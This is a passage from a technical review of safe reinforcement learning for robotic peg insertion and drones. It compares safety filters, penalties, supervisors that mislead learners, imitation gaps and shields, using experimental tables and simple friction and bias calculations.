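In simulation, the drone had to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so it couldn't follow the path exactly without leaving that area. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training method | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps in violation | Time per training step |
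|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| All three changes, $\alpha=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All three changes, $\alpha=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

Adding the filter to a finished policy lowered its task success by about 22 points. Training with the filter recovered about 14 of those points. The limits themselves cause at least part of the remaining loss, because the path leaves the permitted area.

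However, a simple penalty for violations did almost as well in the end. The filtered policy scored less than 4 points higher, while scores typically varied by about 14 points across training runs and starting positions. The filter helped mainly during training, when it nearly eliminated violations. The few that remained occurred because the filter was allowed to exceed the limits slightly when it could not otherwise find a solution.

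Filtered training needed 40% as many steps as plain training to pass a score of 200, but each step took five times as long, so in simulation it would have needed about twice the computing time. It reached 80% of its final score in a tenth as many steps as plain training, or about half the time. The extra computing matters less on a real robot, because at 50 actions a second there are 20 milliseconds between actions, which would be enough for a step of 11.6 milliseconds.

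The policies for the real drone were also trained in simulation. Over five flights each, the policy trained with the filter and $\alpha = 1$ averaged 316.1 out of 375, the plain policy averaged 263.5, and one trained with a penalty of 1 per violation averaged 311.7. Again, the penalty achieved most of the gain in final performance without a filter during training.

The drone's limits applied to position, speed and angle, and its filter had a good model of flight. A filter that is too strict can prevent learning altogether, as happened with Kuo and colleagues' arm at its highest sensitivity. None of the insertion experiments below compares how quickly the same learner improves with and without a force limit, so how much such a limit slows learning in assembly remains largely unmeasured.

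### Which action should the learner record?

When a filter changes an action, the training program can store either the action the policy proposed or the one the robot carried out. In the earlier CAP example, where the policy proposes 0.9 and the robot carries out 0.56, CAP's training program stores 0.9.

Some algorithms, such as PPO, work only if the program stores the action that the policy drew, which here is 0.9. PPO is on-policy, meaning that it learns from actions its current policy drew. It makes each of these actions more or less likely depending on how well it turned out. If the program stored 0.56, PPO would adjust the probability of an action that the policy had not chosen.

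DDPG and SAC can use either version because they are off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions their own policy didn't choose. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe storing the executed action as treating the filter like an expert.

If the program stores proposed actions, nothing in training favors gentler ones, as with CAP. If it stores only executed actions, the critic has no data on actions above 0.56 in that situation and must extrapolate. Overestimating their value would tend to make the actor keep proposing 0.9.

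Penalizing corrections encourages the learner to choose gentler proposals. With $\alpha=1$, proposing 0.9 when the filter applies 0.56 reduces the reward by $0.34^2$, or about 0.12. In the drone experiment, this penalty was too small to make the policy independent of the filter, and the score fell from 214.1 to 31.2 without it. With $\alpha=10$, the average score stayed the same, but the drone still broke its limits when the filter was off.

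### When a force limit prevents insertion

A simple friction model shows when a gentle insertion is possible. A robot pushes a peg into a hole with force $F$. Misalignment turns part of the push into a side load $cF$, and friction against the wall resists with $\mu c F$, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. If a latch or a tight sleeve adds a constant resistance $R$, the peg moves only when

$$F > \frac{R}{1-\mu c}, \qquad \text{provided } \mu c < 1 .$$

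A force limit below this value makes insertion impossible. If $R = 3$ N and $c = 0.4$, the peg needs a push of about 3.9 N when $\mu$ is 0.6 and 5.4 N when $\mu$ is 1.1, so only the first insertion can succeed under a 5 N limit. If the robot aligns the peg better and reduces $c$ to 0.1, the push needed at $\mu = 1.1$ falls to about 3.4 N, which is within the limit.

The simulated insertions by He and Deng fit this pattern. The learned policy's safe success rate was 85.8% overall. It was 100% at a friction coefficient of 0.45, stayed above 72% throughout the training range of 0.6 to 1.1, and fell to 14.9% at 1.25. Making the contact 25% stiffer reduced the safe success rate to 32.5%.

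The force limit had an equally large effect. The safe success rate was above 98% at limits slightly higher than those in training, but fell to zero when the limit was 5.5 N.

The policy receives the force limit as an input and adjusts the rate at which the target moves into the hole. The nominal rate is 15 mm per second, and the policy can set it anywhere from 7.5 to 22.5 mm per second. The commanded rate rose steadily with the force limit, increasing by about 5 mm per second between 6.5 and 9 N. A version without the force limit as an input commanded almost the same rate at every limit.

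The designers built this response into the reward, which includes a target rate that rises with the force limit and falls as the contact force approaches that limit. The experiment therefore shows that the policy needs to know the limit to follow this target, but not that a policy would discover the strategy without such a target.

Adjusting the gain explains only part of the policy's advantage over the fixed-gain controller. In the harder conditions, with force limits up to 7.5 N and friction of at least 0.85, the safe success rate was 72.3% for the policy and 19.3% for the fixed-gain controller. When He and Deng held the trained policy's gain at the middle of its permitted range, its safe success rate fell by 14 percentage points. Most of the 53-point gap therefore probably comes from the policy's small corrections to the movement and its control of the insertion rate.

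The zero success rate at 5.5 N may also be due more to the controller than to the parts. The policy could shift the peg by at most 0.5 mm along each axis and turn it by at most 0.75 degrees about each axis. During one stage of contact, it couldn't correct the position at all because the arm followed a fixed probing motion. In the friction model, these restrictions leave little room to reduce $c$. A policy with more freedom to realign the peg might succeed at a lower force limit.

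Parts that snap together need a minimum force, however well they are aligned. The buckle in Noseworthy and colleagues' test took 15 N to close, so no policy could have closed it under a 10 N limit. The limit has to lie between the force that assembles the part and the force that damages it. If assembling a part takes enough force to damage it, as it might for a worn or badly made connector, neither a better policy nor a better filter can help.

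### When a gentler robot succeeds more often

In the same model, a peg wedges when $\mu c$ reaches 1. Friction then grows at least as fast as the push, so no amount of force moves the peg. The robot has to ease off and realign it, which also protects the parts. Safety and success don't conflict here because misalignment causes both the failure and the high force.

*From Reach to Insert* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case on a real Franka arm. The robot picked up metal pegs in five shapes and inserted them into holes with clearances down to 0.05 mm. One policy, trained to imitate human demonstrations, brought the peg to the hole. A second learned the insertion by trial and error, with a person taking over in risky situations.

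The experiment compared two versions of the insertion policy. In both, the actor chose actions from camera images alone. In the improved version, the critic also received the force and torque at the fingertips, minus the readings taken just after the grasp. Without this subtraction, a slightly different grip could look like a change in contact. The training program also sampled grips more evenly, so that the most common ones didn't dominate the data.

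| Clearance | Demonstrations only | Trial and error, no touch | Trial and error, touch in the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 mm | 57 of 75 | 73 of 75 | 73 of 75 |
| 0.25 mm | 18 of 75 | 59 of 75 | 71 of 75 |
| 0.05 mm | 0 of 75 | 39 of 75 | 50 of 75 |

At the tightest clearance, the success rate rose from 52% to 67%, while the largest fluctuation in the pushing force fell from over 50 N to 20 N. The largest variation in torque fell from over 160 to 90 newton-millimetres. The rise in success at 0.05 mm could be partly chance with 75 trials each, but the improvement at 0.25 mm is clearer. (For 0.25 mm, the paper's text gives a success rate of 79% for the improved version, but the counts in its results table come to about 95%.)

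The reward was 1 for a successful insertion and 0 otherwise, with no force limit or penalty. The lower force probably arose because hard contacts often led to jams, so the critic learned to assign them low values. The critic doesn't choose actions after training, and the actor never receives force readings, so the finished policy can't use them to detect a jam and back off. It must have learned movements that tend to avoid hard contact.

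The gain in safety is not guaranteed, and 20 N would still damage a fragile connector. Avoiding trial and error altogether can also reduce task success. The copied policy failed completely at 0.05 mm because the robot had not learned from the demonstrations how to recover once the peg had shifted in its grip.

A policy can also complete every insertion and still be rough. In *Manifold Generative Annealing for Contact Constraint-Aware Impedance Control Reinforcement Learning Prior*, He, Qi and Liu (2026) simulated inserting a rectangular peg with 1.5 mm of clearance on each side. They set force limits of 30 N along the hole and 20 N sideways, plus limits on torque. They ran ten trials with an accurate model, ten with the socket slightly out of place and ten with biased force readings.

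ATACOM, an existing safe-learning method, turns each action into a movement that should stay within the limits. It completed all 30 insertions, but only 5 safely. In the other 25, the robot exceeded a force or torque limit or jammed. The test continued after the peg was in, so pressing too hard at the end also made a trial unsafe.

Another method, ISSA, filters a learned policy's actions by checking one step ahead. It completed 29 insertions, none of them safely. MGA, a method developed by He and colleagues, uses the same learned policy as a source of suggestions for a planner. The planner simulates many short sequences of movement and stiffness, then corrects the most promising ones using the measured contact. MGA completed all 30 insertions, 28 of them safely. Without the policy's suggestions, it completed 24 safely, so most of the improvement over ISSA came from planning ahead.

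The comparison is small, and its force limits are several times higher than He and Deng's. The learned policies were small networks trained for 200,000 steps, so stronger ones might have done better with ATACOM or ISSA. MGA avoided a trade-off between safety and success partly by doing much more computing for each action, since it simulates 64 candidate sequences in every round of refinement.

### The cost in time

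A tighter force limit did not noticeably slow the successful insertions in He and Deng's experiment. Their main measure of time can give the impression that it did, because it counts every trial that fails or exceeds the force limit as the full 25 seconds. On this measure, the learned policy averaged 12.1 seconds and the fixed-gain controller averaged 18.2. Without the 25-second entries, the averages are about 9.9 and 11.4 seconds, so most of the difference came from the number of safe insertions rather than their speed.

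The delay from approaching a surface gently is more predictable. Under a 5 N limit, CAP allowed the peg to touch down at 9.9 mm per second. At that speed the last 5 mm take half a second, compared with a tenth of a second at 50 mm per second. The delay is small if the surface's position is known. If the surface could be anywhere within 5 cm, the slow approach could take five seconds, which matters on a production line.

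MGA's planner was even slower when it ran on a real arm without the learned policy. In the single insertion that He and colleagues report, the arm lowered a 40 mm wide tool about 107 mm into a pipe with 5 mm of clearance all round. The contact force stayed below 1.4 N in each measured direction, but the insertion took 55 seconds, at an average speed of about 2 mm per second. When the same arm scanned surfaces by touch, it paused its sideways movement whenever the contact force stayed too far from the target, which made the scans take longer, especially on soft foam.

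Limiting force doesn't always make a robot slow, because a robot that avoids jams doesn't lose time recovering from them. In *SHaRe-RL*, the trained policy was on average a second faster than the human expert, despite its force limit.

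## When does a supervisor mislead the learner?

A supervisor can slow the learner down or, worse, teach it behavior that is wrong for the task, and the error may go unnoticed until the supervisor is removed. Most experiments on this used games, simulated navigation and mobile robots, so the assembly examples below are illustrative calculations.

### Advice that stays strong for too long

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the actor settled between the best action $u^*$ and the supervisor's advice $a$. How close it gets to the advice also depends on how steeply the critic's value estimate falls as actions move away from $u^*$. If the critic has learned the true value of every action $u$, $-k(u-u^*)^2$, and the penalty for departing from the advice is $w(u-a)^2$, the actor settles $w/(k+w)$ of the way from $u^*$ to $a$. More training at the same $w$ doesn't bring it closer to $u^*$, because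 this action is already the best one for the combined objective.

If $k=1$, the advice puts the peg 1 mm to one side, and the hole tolerates an error of 0.1 mm, the actor gets within tolerance only when $w$ falls below 1/9. With guided-DDPG's schedule, $w = c/(c+N)$, that takes $8c$ trials, or 8 for $c=1$ and 800 for $c=100$. Until then, the actor aims outside the hole even if its critic is perfect. A lasting error of this kind may partly explain why Fan and colleagues found $c=100$ unstable.

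The wait gets longer as the tolerance shrinks, and is $98c$ trials for a tolerance of 0.01 mm. It also depends on the critic: if $k$ is 0.1, so that the critic gives good and mediocre actions similar values, the wait at the original 0.1 mm tolerance is $89c$ trials.

Guided-DDPG also trains the critic on the supervisor's values, which adds to the bias. Suppose these values have the same shape as the true ones but peak at the advised action, and both sets of training data cover the same actions. The critic's peak then moves $w/(1+w)$ of the way towards the advised action, and with $k=1$ the actor moves the same fraction of the remaining distance. To stay within 0.1 mm, $w$ must fall below about 0.054, which takes about $17.5c$ trials instead of $8c$.

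Errors in the critic can also build up over a trial, because its target for each step includes its own estimate for the next one. If the supervisor overrates every state along its trajectory by an amount $b$, the critic's error in a long trial settles at

$$\frac{w}{1-\gamma+w}\,b .$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 91% of $b$ when $w$ is 0.1, and still half of $b$ when $w$ is 0.01. The learner could therefore keep favouring the supervisor's route well after the weight looks negligible.

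The two replay buffers make the weight harder to interpret. Each update draws equally from both, although the supervisor's buffer is 500 times smaller. Once both are full, each of the supervisor's steps is sampled about 500 times as often as an ordinary step. The supervisor's old advice can still dominate training in states where the learner has little experience of its own.

A small $c$ is the simplest remedy, but a schedule based only on the number of trials ignores the quality of the supervisor's advice. The training program could instead apply the penalty only where the critic assigns a higher value to the supervisor's action than to the actor's. That test is unreliable if the critic learned its values from the supervisor, but removing the critic's guidance may hurt performance, since guided-DDPG did worst when only the actor received guidance. A second critic, trained only on measured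 rewards, could make the comparison while the first continues to receive guidance.

### A straight line through a contact

The supervisor also gives wrong advice when its model is wrong. In the earlier example of five trials near a rim, fitting a straight line across the contact halved the estimated stiffness. Such a line also predicts force where there is none. Suppose a wall pushes back with 50 N per millimetre of depth, and the supervisor fits a straight line through two samples, one from 1 mm before contact and one from 1 mm after.

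| Position | True force | Predicted force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm before contact | 0 N | 0 N |
| First touch | 0 N | 25 N |
| 1 mm deep | 50 N | 50 N |
| 2 mm deep | 100 N | 75 N |

The line fits both samples perfectly, so the fitting error does not reveal that the model is wrong elsewhere. With a target force of 10 N, the supervisor would stop 0.6 mm short of the wall. With a target of 80 N, it would go 2.2 mm deep and press with 110 N. A learner that copies this supervisor learns to stop before contact when the target force is low and to press too hard when it is high.

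Sampling closer to the wall helps only partly. With samples 0.1 mm on either side, the predicted force at first touch falls to 2.5 N, but the slope is still half the true slope. At a depth of 2 mm, the line predicts 52.5 N instead of 100 N.

The smaller trust regions described earlier limit the harm, but they also make the advice less useful, because the optimiser can then recommend only small changes to what the actor already does.

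Fitting free motion and contact separately would remove the error in this example. Two samples inside the wall, at 0.5 and 1 mm, give 25 and 50 N, and a line through them has the right slope and reaches zero at the surface. Sorting the samples is harder, because guided policy search fits one model for each time step, and at a given step the peg may have touched the part in some trials and not in others. Aligning the trials by first contact instead of by clock time would separate the two groups if the sensor registers contact promptly.

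Fan and colleagues rely on the critic instead, because it learns from the robot's measurements and doesn't require the force to be linear. This works only if the supervisor's bad advice, and the values computed from it, lose their influence in time.

### A teacher that knows where the hole is

Advice that is perfect for the supervisor can be useless to the learner if it relies on information the learner lacks. Suppose a hole is equally likely to be 1 mm to the left or 1 mm to the right. In simulation, the planner has the hole's position and moves straight to it, but the learner doesn't have that information.

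If training minimises the squared difference between the learner's target and the planner's, the learner aims for the average of the planner's targets, which lies on the solid material in the middle. If the learner outputs probabilities instead, it goes left or right at random. Neither version learns to feel for the rim and then slide towards the hole, because the planner never has to search.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between teacher and learner the imitation gap. They prove that the best possible copy is an average,

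$$\pi_{copy}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{teacher}(s)\,\big|\,o\big],$$

taken over all the states $s$ that produce the same observation $o$ for the learner.

One example resembles the peg problem. An agent that can see only nearby squares starts in the middle of a line, with the goal at one end. An agent trained to copy a fully informed teacher steps left or right at random until one end comes into view. If the ends are 10 steps away and the agent sees one step ahead, this takes 81 steps on average, compared with 9 for an agent that picks a direction and keeps to it. A peg pressed against a surface would scrape it with each extra step.

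Gradually withdrawing the advice doesn't necessarily fix this. In another example, an agent faces several doors. The first needs a long code to open and gives a reward of 1. One of the others, chosen at random each time, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. A learner that imitates the teacher without knowing which one gives 2 opens one of the uncoded doors at random, which with four doors in total loses two-thirds of a point on average. When the advice stops, the learner has to unlearn this habit and then find the code by chance, so it is worse off than if it had never had a teacher.

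Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, decides state by state how much to imitate. An extra actor learns only by copying the teacher, from the learner's observations. The weight on imitation is

$$w(s) = e^{-\alpha D(s)},$$

where $D(s)$ is the divergence between the teacher's choice and the extra actor's prediction of it. The remaining weight, $1-w(s)$, goes to learning from reward. In the two-hole example, the extra actor can only guess before contact, so $D$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. With an illustrative $\alpha$ of 4, imitation gets a weight of 1/16. Once the peg has found the edge of the hole, the teacher becomes predictable and the weight rises towards 1.

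In the doors task, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1. Learning from reward alone earned 0, pure imitation earned −0.59, and the best of the usual combinations of the two earned −0.17. In a more realistic task, where a simulated robot had to reach given coordinates inside a building, ADVISOR succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for reward alone and 78.2% for a fixed mixture. When the robot had to find a type of object, ADVISOR was ahead after a tenth of the training (22.7% against 11.1% for reward alone) but slightly behind at the end (29.9% against 31.6%).

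ADVISOR also worked well when Weihs and colleagues made the teacher give random advice near the goal of a grid world with rivers of lava. It earned 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.74 for the best fixed or staged combination and 0.02 for imitation alone. ADVISOR gives random advice less weight because such advice is unpredictable.

This check would miss advice that is consistently wrong. The extra actor can easily predict a supervisor that always aims 1 mm too far left, so the weight would stay near 1 and the error would never fade. Guided-DDPG's simple countdown is safer against such mistakes.

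### Limiting what the teacher can use

A different remedy changes the teacher. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, train it to use only information that the learner can recover from its own observations:

1. One network encodes the teacher's observations and another encodes the learner's, both into the same kind of internal description.
2. Training makes the two descriptions match when they come from the same moment and differ when they come from different moments. Details available to only one side tend to drop out.
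3. The policy learns from reward, using the teacher's encoded observations. This training may not alter the encoders, since otherwise they would start to carry the teacher's private information again.
4. The finished policy runs on the learner's encoded observations, with no separate copying stage.

In the first test, the goal was in one of the four corners of a grid, and only the teacher knew which. In the second, the teacher could see all the neighbouring squares, while the learner saw only the three in front of it and had to turn to look for obstacles. The third test was navigation in a 3D world. The table gives the learner's success rate, averaged over five training runs.

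| Training method | Hidden corner | Limited view | 3D navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's recorded actions | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Reward plus an imitation term (COSIL) | 28% | 0% | 8% |
| Penalising the teacher for being hard to copy (SITT) | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward alone, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |

COSIL is the closest of these to a semi-supervisor, although its imitation term aims for a fixed distance from the teacher instead of fading. It did badly on all three tasks, two of which a learner without a teacher solved completely. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the learners the same observations as the teacher, every method matched or nearly matched it, so the failures came from the missing information rather than weak algorithms.

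They also checked whether RAIL had removed information about the target corner from the teacher's encoded observations. A network trained to guess the corner from those observations was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as chance, but it could recover the agent's position perfectly. When the reward could alter the encoders, the teacher still found every corner, but the learner found only 28%.

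RAIL needs the teacher's and the learner's observations from the same moment, which a simulator can supply, and it doesn't guarantee that the learner can reproduce everything the teacher does. Its tests were all simulated, and none involved assembly. For insertion, a more direct version of the same idea is to have the planner plan a search using the same uncertain estimate of the hole's position that the learner will have. This is harder to compute than a straight path, but the learner can copy it. Giving the exact position to the critic is less risky, because the critic scores the learner's own actions, including its searches, and doesn't provide an action to copy.

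### A filter that hides what bad actions do

A safety filter can mislead the learner without giving advice. As with the actions that CAP clips, the filter can make a reckless approach end in the same gentle contact as a careful one, so the learner has no reason to prefer the careful one.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A filter called a shield estimated each possible turn's risk of causing a collision over the next several steps and blocked the risky turns. Some learners also lost 100 points for every blocked turn, the same penalty as for losing a game. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each trained policy won in the version of the task that rewarded aggressive play.

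| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield and penalties | 741 | 925 |

The learners with a shield earned more reward during training, but when the shield was removed, the learner that had trained without one played best. With the shield in place, all four did about equally well, and the differences could be due to chance.

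The penalties helped only partly. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because a blocked turn may come several steps before the collision it would have caused, so the learner has trouble connecting the two. A filter that slows a peg several millimetres above a surface could cause the same problem.

Training without a filter doesn't reliably teach caution either. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an agent without a shield in a grid world with lava reached a reasonable reward but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. Some accidents may reduce the reward too little to change the policy.

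An inaccurate supervisor can also hide good results. If it wrongly blocks a firm push, the learner never finds out that a firm push seats the connector. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) avoids this by building its supervisor, called a shield, from a list of recorded mistakes. The shield blocks an action only in states where that action has already caused a catastrophe. Robots can share the list so that none repeats another's mistake, but each mistake still has to happen once. A real connector also almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the list would rarely apply. A network that generalises from the list to similar states could again block safe pushes.

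### Does it matter if the learner depends on the filter?

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that the learner's dependence on the filter is not a problem if the filter stays on after training. The Snake results support this, as does a proof by Oh and colleagues that learning under a perfect filter does not reduce final performance if the same filter stays in place.

Training without the filter can also lead to chattering, a jerky back-and-forth in which the policy keeps outputting forbidden actions and the filter keeps stopping them. In the simulated drone experiment, with the filter on, a policy trained without the filter or any penalty changed its commands about twice as fast as one trained with the filter and a correction penalty of $\alpha = 1$. If a peg is near a rim, chattering could cause a series of small blows. A simple penalty for violations also reduced chattering, so training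 with the filter is not the only way to reduce it.

Keeping the filter on seems the better default for assembly, but then the filter must not fail. Policies trained with CAP almost always exceeded the force limit when run without it, and violations still occurred with CAP when it had the wrong controller settings. The robot should therefore stop moving if the filter stops running.

A learned filter can also get worse during training. As the policy becomes safer, it produces fewer dangerous examples, and a filter trained only on recent data may lose the ability to recognise danger. *FAITH* (2026) describes a method that keeps earlier unsafe and near-limit steps in the filter's training data to address this.

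Sometimes the robot can't keep using the filter after training, perhaps because the filter computes too slowly or relies on a sensor available only in the laboratory. The learner then has to learn the limits itself. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the critic on the action the robot carried out, one of the two ways of recording actions compared earlier. This makes sense if the filter will be removed.

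Penalising corrections makes the learner less dependent on the supervisor, but the earlier drone results showed that it can still perform poorly or erratically without one. With a small penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$), the simulated drone's score fell from 212.6 to 11.2 when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off. At $\alpha = 10$, the average score held up, but the standard deviation rose from 14 to 50 points. At $\alpha = 100$, the score was steadier, at about 202 with or without the filter.

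*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) combines a filter during training with a reward based on the same safety function. The reward gives the policy information about safety before a collision happens, so it may be easier to learn from than the lump penalties in Snake. A real humanoid robot using a policy trained this way in simulation avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. The paper's proof covers only the filtered motion, so it doesn't guarantee that the finished policy is safe without the filter.

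Another option is to withdraw the filter gradually. Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot lost points for hitting the obstacle, but the trial continued. It never learned to reach the goal without a filter. With a full filter it did, but it drove straight through the obstacle when the filter was off. Its critic gave high values to positions inside the obstacle, as long as the robot faced the goal.

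In the gradual version, near the obstacle the robot carried out a blend of the filter's action and the policy's, much like the blend in UniBYD, with the filter's weight $\beta$ falling steadily to 0. (The paper also gives 0 as the starting value, which must be a misprint for 1.) The learner learned to reach the goal first and to avoid the obstacle later. By the end it did both without the filter and could also recover after a collision.

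A third version, which only penalised the learner for differing from the filter, learned neither skill. The paper omits the minus sign from that penalty, which makes it a reward for disagreement. If the program contained the same error, this result is not evidence about penalties.

The gradual method works by letting the learner experience the danger once it is otherwise competent. This is harmless in a simulator, but on real parts it would bring back the hard contacts that the filter was there to prevent, just later in training.

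### Signs to watch during training

The intervention rate is the easiest sign to record. In Guerrier and colleagues' gradual version, it fell almost to zero as the robot learned to avoid the obstacle. A rate that stays high while success improves suggests that the policy relies on the filter for safety, as CAP's policies did. A low rate is a good sign only if the robot is still doing the task, because a robot that hovers above the part never triggers a force filter. The average size of the corrections is also worth recording, because a filter that trims every action slightly has the same intervention rate as one that reverses every action.

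Disagreement between the supervisor and the critic can reveal bad advice. The training program can record

$$\Delta = Q(s,u(s)) - Q(s,a),$$

the critic's rating of the actor's choice minus its rating of the supervisor's. If $\Delta$ stays positive and trials confirm that the actor's choice works better, the advice should lose its weight, however few trials have passed. If trials show the opposite, the critic is at fault. Agreement is harder to interpret. It means little if the critic trained on the supervisor's values, or if the optimiser's trust region has become so small that it repeats the actor's behavior. An actor trained only to copy the supervisor, like the one in ADVISOR, adds a separate check: if it can't predict the advice, the supervisor is probably using information that the learner lacks.

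The most direct way to test whether a learner depends on its supervisor is to measure its performance without it. Könighofer and colleagues paused training every 10,000 steps and played 1,000 games with the shield off, and Guerrier and colleagues ran 15 trials every 100,000 steps, with and without the filter. A widening gap between the scores with and without the supervisor shows growing dependence long before the supervisor is removed for good. In assembly, this test is best run in simulation, or on a soft dummy part with the arm's force set low, because a policy that depends on its supervisor may hit hardest when the supervisor is off.
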